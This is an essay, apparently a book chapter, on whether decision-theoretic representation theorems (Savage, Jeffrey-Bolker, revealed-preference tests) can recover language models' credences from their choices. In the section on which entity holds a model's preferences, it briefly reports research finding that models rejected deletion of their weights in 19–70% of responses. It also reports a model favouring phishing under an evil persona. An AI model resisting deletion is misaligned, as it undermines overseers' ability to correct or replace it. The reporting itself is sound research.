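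The agent makes the same choices from the urn in both models, so we cannot tell from them whether it has a credence of 1/3 in black or no single credence. A language model that made these choices would violate the sure-thing principle, and Savage's method could not measure its credences. To conclude that it had no determinate credences, we would also need premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that an agent has determinate credences only if it satisfies the axioms.

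## Jeffrey and Bolker: credences from preferences between propositions

Ramsey and Savage both derive credences from an agent's ranking of gambles, but some of these gambles make little sense. If one of the outcomes is drinking lemonade in hot weather, Savage's theory requires the agent to rank an act that leads to that outcome when the weather is cold. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Coin tosses do not affect the weather, so anyone ranking this gamble has to imagine a world where they do.

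Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) replaces gambles with propositions. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions as news, and prefers A to B if it would rather learn that A is true than that B is. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, describe this kind of preference as a disposition to welcome information, whereas Savage's is a disposition to make choices.

We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which a sentence is true. "It will rain", "I will take the umbrella" and "I will have a comfortable stroll" all express propositions, and the agent has a credence and a utility for each. In Savage's theory, the first would describe an event, the second an act and the third an outcome. For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Jeffrey's theory doesn't need constant acts, because the agent can directly rank a comfortable stroll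 against a miserable one.

An agent's acts can also affect how likely other things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The natural states are the lengths of life the smoker might have, but quitting changes their probabilities, and the sure-thing principle is reasonable only if acts don't change the probabilities of states. Savage's theory therefore requires other states, such as the ways the smoker's body might react to tobacco. Jeffrey's theory uses the probability of a long life given that the smoker quits, so the smoker can describe the problem in terms of length of life.

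### Desirability

Jeffrey's term for the utility of a proposition is desirability. A proposition can usually come true in better and worse ways, and its desirability is the average over those ways, weighted by how likely they are. If A and B are incompatible, then

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In Broome's example, you might go for a swim with friends, and you might get cramp while swimming. Suppose your credence is 0.18 that you will swim without cramp, which has a desirability of 10, and 0.02 that you will swim and get cramp, which has a desirability of −40. The desirability of swimming is then (0.18 × 10 − 0.02 × 40)/0.2 = 5. The desirability of getting cramp is itself an average over drowning and not drowning, and we could divide those possibilities further. No proposition in the theory is a final outcome whose value is independent of what the agent believes.

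If we knew an agent's desirabilities, we could work backward to its credences. Let T be a proposition that is true in every possible world, such as "it will rain or it won't". Since T is equivalent to "A or not-A", its desirability is P(A)des(A) + (1 − P(A))des(not-A), and therefore

P(A) = (des(T) − des(not-A)) / (des(A) − des(not-A)).

This resembles Ramsey's formula, but Ramsey measured utilities before using it. Jeffrey starts with only the agent's ranking of propositions, so we have to find out how much of P and des the ranking determines.

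### Bolker's conditions

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. Three of his conditions concern the stock of propositions that the agent ranks:

- It is a Boolean algebra. If it contains A and B, it also contains "not-A" and "A or B".
- It is complete. It contains the disjunction ("A or B or C or …") of any collection of its members, even an infinite one. This is a different requirement from completeness of preferences.
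- It is atomless. Any proposition in it that could be true divides into two more specific ones that could also be true.

The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the contradiction, which is true in no possible world. The ranking has to be complete and transitive, and it must also satisfy three axioms:

- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B rank equally, "A or B" ranks equally with both.
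- Impartiality: suppose A and B are incompatible and rank equally, and "A or C" ranks equally with "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and does not rank equally with them. Then "A or D" ranks equally with "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with both.
- Continuity: suppose a sequence of ever weaker or ever stronger propositions has A as its limit, and A ranks strictly between B and C. Then, from some point on, every proposition in the sequence also ranks strictly between B and C.

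Completeness and atomlessness of the algebra are richness axioms. Averaging is a fairly undemanding coherence axiom. It requires that news be no better than the best way it could be true and no worse than the worst way. Broome notes that averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom, because independence covers mixtures in any proportions, while joining A and B with "or" leaves their probabilities fixed. Averaging also rules out propositions with zero probability, because if B had zero probability, "A or B" would be as desirable as A, even if B were much worse.

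Impartiality is harder to interpret, but it supplies the theory's test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are neutral news, with a desirability of 0, and C is good news, with a desirability of 10. The agent's credence in each of A and C is 0.2. If its credence in B is also 0.2, "A or C" and "B or C" both have a desirability of 5. If its credence in B is 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 4, because B is now more likely than C to be the true part. An agent that is indifferent between the two disjunctions therefore considers A and B equally probable. Impartiality guarantees that the test gives the same answer whichever C we use, just as Savage's P4 guarantees that the choice of prize does not matter.

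The impartiality axiom has had little support as a demand of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeffrey's comment: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome complains that we can explain impartiality only by assuming the averaging formula that the theorem is supposed to prove, though he thinks P4 is no better. In notes for a talk also titled *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) still listed doing without impartiality as a philosophical challenge, more than 30 years after the theorem.

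If two propositions rank equally, we can find the ratio of their probabilities by dividing both into parts that the test shows are equally probable. If A consists of two such parts and B of three, A is two-thirds as probable as B. Propositions that rank equally with T get exact credences, because T has a credence of 1. For example, if an agent does not care how a coin lands, its preferences can show that its credence in heads is 1/2.

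### Many credences for one ranking

The test does not work for propositions at different places in the ranking, and there the preferences leave credences partly open. Suppose P and des fit an agent's preferences. Bolker proved that another pair, P′ and des′, fits the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition X in the ranking,

P′(X) = P(X)(c·des(X) + d)

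des′(X) = (a·des(X) + b) / (c·des(X) + d).

The numbers must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the propositions in the same order
- c·des(T) + d = 1, which keeps the credence in T at 1
- c·des(X) + d > 0 for every X, which keeps every credence positive

If c = 0, then d = 1, the credences stay the same, and the desirabilities change only in their zero and unit. Any other value of c changes the credences too.

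Suppose an agent's credence in A is 0.5 and the desirability of A is 1 and of not-A is −1, so the desirability of T is 0. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. Then ad − bc = 1, and c·des(T) + d = 1. The third condition also holds if nothing in the ranking has a desirability of −2 or less. The table includes a fair coin whose result the agent does not care about and considers independent of A.

| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
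|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| A or heads | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not-A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The credence in A has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, but the ranking is the same. In the second pair, not-A is much less desirable, which offsets the higher credence in A. A 75% chance of 2/3 and a 25% chance of −2 still average out to 0, the desirability of T.

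If the agent cares only about A, it ranks each proposition X by the odds of A given X, which are P(A and X) to P(not-A and X). Moving from P to P′ multiplies the first number by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. This triples the odds for every X, so the order doesn't change. The ranking shows which news would be stronger evidence for A, but not how likely A is to begin with. In this case c can be any number between −1 and 1, and the credence in A can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. If a language model cared only about whether a patient had kidney disease, we couldn't tell from its ranking of news whether its credence in the disease was 70% or 7%.

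The fitting credences can also differ in how they rank two propositions by probability. With c = 0.5, A is more probable than not-A, and with c = −0.5 it is less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that some difference of this kind is inevitable, because the algebra is infinite and two different probability functions on it cannot put all its propositions in the same order.

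An agent's preferences can therefore satisfy all of Bolker's axioms without fixing its credences. Anyone who accepts premise 1 of the sceptical argument then has a reason to doubt that even a perfectly coherent agent with a very rich ranking has determinate credences. This reason does not depend on state-dependent utility, which causes non-uniqueness in Savage's theory.

According to Broome, Bolker and Jeffrey explained the difference from Savage by saying that his theory draws on a larger body of preferences. Suppose the earlier bicycle and pencil have utilities of 100 and 0, and an agent's credence in rain is 0.3. A bet that pays the bicycle if it rains and the pencil otherwise is worth 30. The closest proposition in Jeffrey's theory is "either it rains and I get a bicycle, or it stays dry and I get a pencil". If the agent thinks that, whatever the weather, it has a 1% chance of getting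 a bicycle and a 50% chance of getting a pencil, the two parts of the proposition have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.35, and the proposition's desirability is only about 0.85. This differs from the bet's value because it depends on the agent's credences about getting each prize as well as its credence in rain.

### Unbounded desirabilities and extra judgments

Credences become unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. The third condition requires c·des(X) + d to be positive for every X. If c is positive, a sufficiently bad proposition violates this, and if c is negative, a sufficiently good one does. So c must be 0, and P′ is the same as P.

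If desirabilities are bounded either above or below, other credences can fit the same preferences. Most theories based on gambles exclude unbounded utilities, because an agent who had them could construct a gamble with infinite expected utility by assigning suitable probabilities to better and better prizes. Jeffrey's agent cannot assign probabilities to prizes at will, so the problem does not arise. But Broome points out that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes a ranking unbounded in both directions. Such a ranking has no best or worst proposition, but the same is true of some bounded rankings. No finite set of a model's answers could show that its desirabilities were unbounded.

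Desirabilities with a wide but limited range still narrow the possible credences. If they run from −100 to 100, with T at 0, then c must be between −0.01 and 0.01. If a proposition has a credence of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, the same ranking is then compatible with any credence in it from 0.495 to 0.505. If a proposition has a credence of 0.001 and a desirability of 100, the ranking is compatible with almost any credence between 0 and 0.002. The ranking nearly fixes credences in propositions about as desirable as T, but credences in the best and worst possibilities can vary proportionally much more.

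In a 1999 book, the philosopher James Joyce accepted that reasonable conditions on preferences do not determine credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested adding the agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely, and giving those judgments their own axioms. The manuscript *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* notes that in Joyce's theorem a unique probability function represents these judgments, however they relate to preferences, and that Jeffrey had stated the idea in 1974.

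In the example with A and the coin, if the agent considers A exactly as likely as heads, then c = 0 and its credence in A is 0.5. If it considers A more likely than heads, we learn only that its credence is above 0.5. A researcher could easily ask a language model for this comparison, but the answer would be a statement about likelihood, and we turned to preferences because we did not know what a model's statements about likelihood measured.

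Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, instead adds preferences about conditionals, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". Savage's acts are then combinations of conditionals. If T has a desirability of 0, the desirability of "if A then g, and if not-A then h" is

P(A)des(A and g) + P(not-A)des(not-A and h).

The weights are the agent's credences in A and not-A themselves, information that Jeffrey's disjunctions don't provide. In the numerical example, suppose the agent also cares about a prize, and that "A and I win the prize" has a desirability of 3. Consider the prospect "if A, I win the prize, and if not-A, nothing changes". With the original credences and desirabilities, it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as A. With the transformed ones, it is worth 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the 2/3 assigned to A. Asking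 the agent to compare the prospect with A would therefore distinguish the original credences and desirabilities from the transformed ones.

Bradley proves that preferences of this kind fix a single probability function, and desirabilities apart from their unit. The proof allows an outcome's utility to vary between states, but it requires a supply of neutral propositions with a credence of 1/2, like the one Ramsey began with. It also assumes that any two prospects, however different in value, can be made equally desirable by adding conditions, which Bradley admits is a strong assumption. The agent also has to rank conditionals such as "if the coin lands heads, tomorrow will be fine", which brings back some of the strange objects that Jeffrey had removed.

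### Propositions and sentences

Jeffrey's theory seems a natural fit for language models, since they read and write sentences. A researcher can describe two states of affairs and ask which the model would prefer, without constructing a bet. Mazeika and colleagues gave models forced choices of nearly this kind.

The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the framework because it lets an agent have credences and preferences about itself, including about what it will choose, and because it doesn't make the agent rank things it considers impossible. Elliott (2017) supports the first point in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, noting that Savage's probability function covers only events that do not depend on the agent's choice, so it assigns no credence to acts or to anything that depends on them. It leaves out, for example,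 "the answer I am about to give is correct", which is often what users most want to know. Some philosophers deny that agents have credences about what they are currently deciding. Elliott replies that people can be confident they will choose a caffeinated drink even while they are choosing.

Elliott also notes the disadvantage that a preference for one piece of news over another is a mental state, which we can't observe as directly as a choice. A person's choice can even conflict with that preference, as in Broome's example of a game between you and a twin who thinks like you. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that person gets 7 and the other gets 0. If there is a 90% chance that your twin will act as you do, the news that you will be nice is worth 4.5 and the news that you will be nasty is worth 1.6. But your choice does not influence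 your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. You may therefore choose the option that would be worse news. A model might do the same, so asking what it would do won't always show which news it would prefer.

The word "or" causes another problem, because people often take "you can have cake or fruit" as an offer to choose, which makes it as good as the better of the two. A model that preferred cake and read the prompt this way would rank "cake or fruit" equally with cake and seem to violate averaging. The researcher has to make clear that the model would be told only that it was getting one of the two, not which one.

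A deeper difficulty is that many sentences can express the same proposition. "It will rain" is true in exactly the same worlds as "it will rain and the coin will land heads, or it will rain and the coin will not land heads", so the two sentences must have the same credence and the same place in the ranking. If a model ranks them differently, its preferences are between sentences rather than propositions, and Bolker's theorem does not apply to them. Researchers can test this only on pairs they already know to be equivalent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every pair of sentences in first-order logic, whether they are equivalent.

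Mathematics is an extreme case. Since "17 × 23 = 391" is true in every possible world, it expresses the same proposition as T, so the agent must be certain of it and can't regard it as good news. "17 × 23 = 401" expresses the contradiction, which the agent can't rank at all. A model may well be unsure of a calculation, but the theory can't represent that uncertainty.

The propositions we can put to a language model cannot satisfy atomlessness, because a model can take in only so much text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million tokens has roughly 10^5,000,000 possible prompts. These can express only finitely many propositions, and every finite Boolean algebra has atoms, propositions that cannot be divided further. Atomlessness looks easy to satisfy in English because we can always make a sentence more specific by adding "and the next toss of this coin will land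 heads", but repeated additions eventually make the sentence too long for the model.

The completeness of the algebra would be a problem even if sentences could be as long as we liked. We could in principle number all the sentences of a language, but a complete atomless algebra has too many propositions to number, so Bolker's agent must rank propositions that no sentence expresses. Elliott asks why even an ideally rational agent should have a credence about every way the world might be.

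In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) treat an agent with the full algebra as an idealized benchmark. Their bounded agents start with a coarser set of propositions and split them into finer ones as they think. In one example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. At first they consider only whether to divide it or fight over it. Then they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they split "we divide the orange" into better and worse ways of dividing it.

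A model's ranking could likewise cover only the distinctions raised in a prompt. It would be too coarse for Bolker's theorem, but researchers could still test whether it satisfies averaging. Suppose a model playing the arborist prefers "we divide the orange" both to "we divide the orange and I get the seeds" and to "we divide the orange and I don't get the seeds". The last two propositions cover every way of dividing the orange, so no credences and desirabilities could fit both preferences.

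## Whether a language model has one ordering, and whether it is rich enough

The theorems of Ramsey, Savage and Bolker all assume an agent that already has preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that language models meet even that condition. They wrote that models did not plan far ahead and had "no robust ways of bending the world to their will". Offering a model bets does little to reveal its preferences when it can't collect the winnings. It may still answer as someone who wanted the money would, but then it is unclear whose preferences the answer expresses.

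### Whether models have goals

Part of this doubt is out of date. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses coding agents, which are models with tools such as a code editor and a file system. A coding agent breaks a request into smaller goals, writes code across several files, runs tests, and tries something else if the tests fail. The natural explanation is that it wants the program to work and believes the fault is in a certain place. Goldstein and Levinstein also think the lack of a body matters little, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires.

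An agent's choices have consequences that hypothetical bets lack. Suppose a coding agent can inspect only one of two files before making a repair. If it wants the tests to pass, it has a reason to open the file more likely to contain the bug, and its choice is a real bet on where the bug is.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. A user's prompt supplies the agent's goals, and each session starts with no memory of the last. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape what the agent does, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a slight change in wording can produce very different behavior. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

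Whether a representation theorem applies to an agent should not depend on where the agent's goals come from. An employee told to repair a program can prefer one repair to another, and that preference can be evidence of the employee's beliefs. But a goal taken from a prompt may give an agent preferences about very little. An agent that ranks repairs in an orderly way may have no attitude to winning a bicycle if it rains in Chicago, and Savage's theorem requires an orderly ranking that includes such bets as well.

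Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. One is that each session creates a separate agent, so a chess session and a poetry session need not share goals. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied behavior. If so, a model that picks the bicycle over the pencil may do so only because it expects the questioner to approve. An experimenter would then infer the wrong utilities, although the model's bets might still reflect its credences.

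How orderly behavior has to be before we can speak of preferences depends on what preferences are. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behavior well. A good explanation lets us make accurate predictions in many circumstances without too much work. "The apple wanted to reach the ground" is a poor explanation because we can't tell in advance when the apple will want this. "The model believes Lu is a professor of French history" is a better one because it lets us predict that the model will say Lu teaches students and reads French.

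Interpretationism allows a model to have beliefs despite some inconsistency, just as people have beliefs despite slips of the tongue. Lederman and Mahowald say that a model whose answers were radically inconsistent on every subject would have no beliefs. A representation theorem is much stricter, because a single cycle among thousands of preferences violates its axioms. A model could therefore have preferences in the interpretationist's sense without having the ordering that Savage's theorem requires.

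### Whose preferences they would be

A company may run one set of weights in millions of conversations at once, so it is not obvious which entity the preferences belong to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates:

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights and architecture, wherever they run | It behaves very differently in different conversations. |
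| A physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model | It may process many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between data centers. |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change partway through. |
| A thread | One conversation, even if the company switches models during it | The new model has to build its own internal states from the transcript. |
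| A persona | A stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant | One conversation can contain several personas. |

The philosopher David Chalmers favors the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, or one of two views based on personas. They argue for the virtual instance on the grounds that a model carries more from word to word than the text it has written. When Anthropic's Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found that it represented "rabbit" before it began the next line. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would have the words so far but not the plan, and might end on "habit" instead.

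A model's preferences can change with its persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern in a model's internal activity that indicates how much it likes a task. For the ordinary assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the pattern became strong for phishing. An experimenter who pooled answers from both personas would average two opposed rankings.

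Training can also change what a model counts as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares models trained to identify with different things, such as their weights or a single running instance, and finds that they differ in what they try to preserve. Versions trained to identify with their weights together with their tools, access and memory rejected deletion of the weights in 19–70% of responses, depending on the model. In four of the five models, they did so less often than versions trained to identify with their weights alone. A model's ranking of outcomes such as "your weights are deleted" therefore depends on what it counts as itself.

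The choice of entity affects how to run an experiment. Most forced-choice studies ask each question in a new conversation. If each conversation is a separate agent, a ranking built from 1,000 answers combines one preference from each of 1,000 agents. Asking all the questions in one conversation would avoid this, but the model could then adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones.

A good reply to this worry is that all the new conversations start from the same state, apart from the question. A preference is partly a matter of what an agent would choose if offered something else. We can never go back and make a person the other offer, but we can make it to a model by starting another copy. The answers then describe a single starting state, even if each comes from a separate conversation.

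But the starting state includes the prompt. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing consistency only within that role. This makes sense as a test of coherence, because there is no reason for two roles to agree. But any credences the test recovers belong to the model in that role. Another test, without the role, would be needed to show whether the ordinary assistant has the same credences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that the classical theory presumes a single agent, while results on language models vary with the prompt, the version and the subject.

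### Completeness and the small-improvement test

Suppose we settle on one entity, such as the assistant at the start of a conversation. Savage's first postulate requires that it can compare any two acts. Forced choice doesn't establish this. A model told to reply with "A" or "B" will usually do so, but it might find the options equally good, have no view about how they compare, or form a view only when it reads the question.

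Philosophers separate the first two cases with the small-improvement test. If A and B are equally good, even a slight improvement to A makes it better than B. So if a slightly improved A is still not preferred to B, the two were not equally good. Someone who cannot choose between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if the law firm raises its offer by 100 dollars. If so, the two careers are incomparable for that person, at least for now.

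GPT-4o split evenly between 3,000 dollars and a car, which Mazeika and colleagues interpreted as indifference. The model chose the car over 1,000 dollars and 10,000 dollars over the car, but those sums are too far from 3,000 for a small-improvement test. A model that found the car incomparable with every sum from 2,000 to 8,000 dollars would have given the same answers.

A better test would offer 3,100 dollars. The model presumably prefers 3,100 dollars to 3,000, so if 3,000 dollars is exactly as good as the car, 3,100 must be better. If the extra 100 dollars raises the score for the money by 0.1, then at a temperature of 1 the model will choose the money about 52.5% of the time. The experimenter would need roughly 1,500 answers before that difference from 50% exceeds the usual margin of error.

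Suppose that after many more answers the model is still evenly split between the car and 3,100 dollars. This rules out indifference, but the cause could be either incomparability or an ordering that changes between conversations. Perhaps its reasoning happens to focus on savings in half its conversations, where it ranks both sums above the car, and on commuting in the other half, where it ranks the car above both. The model then forms a complete ordering in each conversation, but the pooled answers look like incomparability.

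An experimenter could check this by letting the model begin to reason, copying the conversation at that point, and asking each copy to choose. If all the copies of one conversation take the car and all the copies of another take the money, the model settled its preference during the conversation. The experimenter could also reword the question. If the model always takes the car, but always takes the money when "car" is replaced with "automobile", its answers to each wording are consistent but it has no stable preference between the options.

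The same test works on bets. Suppose a model is split between a bet on rain and 6 tickets in the 20-ticket lottery, and is still split when we offer 7, 8 and 9 tickets. More tickets are better, so the bet cannot be exactly as good as all four ticket offers. The model's choices would fix its credence in rain only within a range.

### Telling close gambles apart

Savage's P6 requires events of arbitrarily small probability. Very improbable events are easy to describe to a model. For example, "A fair coin lands heads on each of its next 1,000 tosses" has a probability of about 1 in 10^301. As with Bolker's theorem, a limit on prompt length sets a lower bound on the probability of the events we can describe, but no experiment is likely to get near it.

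The limit on how finely a model responds is more important in practice. Computers store a model's scores as rounded numbers. In one common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so if the scores for "A" and "B" are in that range, they are either equal or at least 0.125 apart. In the earlier example, the gap between the scores is ten times the difference in expected utility, and the prize has a utility of 1. One step then corresponds to a difference of 0.0125 in credence, which is more than one ticket in a lottery of 100. More precise arithmetic would make the steps smaller but would not eliminate them.

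Coarse responses can also violate transitivity, which is a coherence axiom. Suppose the model's scores tie when it compares a bet on rain with 32 tickets out of 100, and tie again when it compares the bet with 33 tickets. If ties mean indifference, transitivity requires the model to be indifferent between 32 and 33 tickets. But it prefers 33, because that comparison is obvious.

This is the same pattern as a failed small improvement. A range of one or two tickets in 100 could easily come from rounding, but a range from 30 to 45 tickets suggests that the model has no settled view of how the bet compares with them.

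People have the same limitation. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce imagined a long row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, though anyone can taste it between the first and the last. If premise 2 of the sceptical argument means only that a model cannot make infinitely fine distinctions, it is true, but the same holds for every human being. Someone who accepts premise 1 would then have to either conclude that people lack determinate credences too, or allow a credence to count as determinate when preferences fix it only within a narrow range.

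### The same outcome in every state

Savage's theory also requires constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state. Elliott points out that some of these are impossible, because a state can rule out an outcome. Suppose the states for the doctor's patient are "kidney disease" and "no kidney disease". The outcome "the doctor catches the disease early" is possible only in the first state, so nobody could perform an act that leads to it in both.

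A model might print a letter anyway when asked to rank such an act, but it would be hard to tell what it had ranked. It may have substituted a story that makes sense, such as one in which a healthy patient receives a false diagnosis, which is a different and worse outcome.

Experimenters can avoid contradictions by using prizes that are possible in any state, such as a $100 donation to a charity. But if nobody will make the donation, the same thing happens whether the model picks "A" or "B". If outcomes are what actually happens, every hypothetical gamble is a constant act with the same outcome, and the model has no basis for preferring one to another. Its preferences must therefore be over the outcomes described in the prompt.

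This is workable, since people also have preferences about things they only imagine. The experimenter has to describe the prize the same way for every state and check that the model has not filled in different details. Even an identical prize may be worth more in some states than in others, which is a separate problem for measuring credences.

### What Savage's theorem leaves out

Even an agent with all the preferences Savage requires would get credences only in sets of states, which is why, as Elliott noted, the theorem leaves out anything that depends on the agent's choice. Consider a coding agent that has time to edit one of two files:

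| | The bug is in file 1 | The bug is in file 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit file 1 | The tests pass | The tests fail |
| Edit file 2 | The tests fail | The tests pass |

Savage's theorem can supply a credence that the bug is in file 1, because that claim corresponds to a state. "The tests will pass" doesn't correspond to a state, because the tests might pass or fail in either state, depending on which file the agent edits. If the agent had already decided to edit file 1, its credence that the tests would pass should equal its credence that the bug is there. Before it decides, its credence that the tests will pass also depends on how likely it thinks it is to edit each file, and the theorem supplies no credences about the agent's own choices.

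Dividing the states more finely does not solve the problem. If every state settled whether the tests would pass, every edit would have the same result in a given state, and there would be no reason to choose one over another. Elliott shows that the problem affects nearly every theorem that represents acts in Savage's way, as well as Anscombe and Aumann's theorem.

We could add credences for the missing propositions, but the agent's preferences between acts would barely constrain them, so many different additions would fit equally well. Elliott also suspects that whatever determines the missing credences helps determine the others. If the agent's evidence, rather than its preferences, determines its credence that the tests will pass, that evidence probably also helps determine its credence that the bug is in file 1. This would count against premise 1, the claim that preferences are the only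 source of determinate credences.

The gap concerns only what the agent is now choosing. Once a model has given an answer, an experimenter can start a new conversation and offer bets on whether that answer is correct. The answer is then a fixed part of the situation, so its correctness can be a state.

### More answers than any person could give

Models can answer far more questions than people can, which makes them much better subjects in one respect. Savage's theorem requires preferences over a vast number of acts, and a person gets tired, bored or influenced by earlier questions long before an experimenter has asked about many of them. Andrews argues that the rapid growth in the number of comparisons, which limits such tests on people, may be an advantage with models because their answers are easy to collect.

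In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) had two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, choose from sets of Apple Watches. They used 18 watches and 8,807 sets, including every pair and every set of three. Each model chose from each set 2,000 times, making more than 17 million choices in total. A person making one choice every ten seconds, day and night, would need over five years to make that many.

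The researchers wanted to know whether the choices fit a random utility model. In such a model, each choice follows a strict ranking of the 18 watches. The ranking may differ from one choice to the next, but how often each ranking occurs can't depend on which watches are on offer. This standard is lenient, because it allows any mixture of the more than 6 quadrillion possible rankings. The models fitted by Mazeika and colleagues, which gave each outcome an average utility with a random spread, are a special case of random utility models.

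The standard still rules out some patterns of choice. If a model picks watch X over watch Y 60% of the time, adding watch Z to the set cannot raise X's share above 60%, because any ranking that puts X above both Y and Z also puts X above Y.

Neither model's choices fit any mixture of rankings, although DeepSeek's came closer. A habit of picking the first watch listed could not explain this if it were equally strong in every set. The researchers shuffled the watches each time, so such a habit would give each watch in a set the same extra chance of being picked, and a mixture of rankings can reproduce that. The habit's strength would have to vary with the set, or the watches on offer would have to affect how the model judged each one.

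The result shows that, for these models, "the model's ranking of the watches" is at best an approximation, even if we allow the ranking to vary at random. It does not show that the models' choices were chaotic, because a test with 17 million choices can detect very small departures. An approximate ranking of watches also falls far short of an ordering of everything. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster point out that the attitudes to risk they inferred from models' choices between investment portfolios need not carry over to other kinds of choice, as people's attitudes to risk often don't.

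A model's ability to answer so many questions therefore helps only partly with Savage's requirements. It removes the practical limit on how many preferences we can record, but it doesn't show that those preferences existed before we asked or that they belong to a single ordering.

### What a finite set of choices can establish

The best known of the finite-data theorems Andrews uses comes from the economist Sydney Afriat, who in 1967 worked out when a list of purchases is consistent with maximizing some utility function.

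Suppose we give a model 10 dollars to spend on apples and pears, at two different sets of prices:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Round 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

In round 1, the model could have bought the round 2 basket for 8 dollars and used the other 2 dollars for more fruit. If it always prefers more fruit to less, it must prefer the round 1 basket. But in round 2 it could have bought the round 1 basket for 8 dollars, so it must also prefer the round 2 basket. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

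The general condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. One basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more. It is revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons leads from it to the other. GARP requires that if one basket is revealed preferred to another, the agent never bought the second when the first would have cost less.

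Afriat's theorem is that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best the agent could afford. (With a concave function, each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before.) A computer can check GARP quickly. It can also measure how serious a failure is by finding how far we must shrink the budgets in these comparisons to remove the contradiction. In the example, we must shrink them to 80% of their original size.

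Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a test from this family on nearly 40 models' choices in structured moral dilemmas. At least one model from each major provider behaved roughly as if it had stable moral preferences. But Afriat's theorem concerns only utilities. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what it is buying, so we couldn't infer anything about a model's credences from its passing the test.

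### A finite test that includes credences

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito extended the approach to uncertainty in 2015. Their agent buys claims that pay a dollar if a certain state occurs. Suppose we give a model 10 dollars to spend on rain claims and dry claims:

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 18 rain claims and 8 dry claims |
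| Round 2 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 7 rain claims and 12 dry claims |

Let u′(x) be the value of a little more money to an agent who already has x dollars. If the model maximizes expected utility, it will buy claims until the last cent spent on rain is worth as much as the last cent spent on dry weather. In round 1, this means that

0.20/0.80 = P(rain)u′(18) / (P(dry)u′(8)).

If the utility function is concave, u′(18) is no greater than u′(8). So P(rain)/P(dry) is at least 0.20/0.80, and the model's credence in rain is at least 0.2. In round 2 the model buys more dry claims, so by the same reasoning its credence in rain is at most 0.4.

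These two purchases fit every credence from 0.2 to 0.4, each with a suitable concave utility function. More rounds at prices in between could narrow the range. If the model bought more rain claims than dry claims when rain claims were priced at 30 cents and dry claims at 70, its credence would have to be at least 0.3. A finite set of purchases will usually leave a range of credences, whereas Savage's theorem would give a single number.

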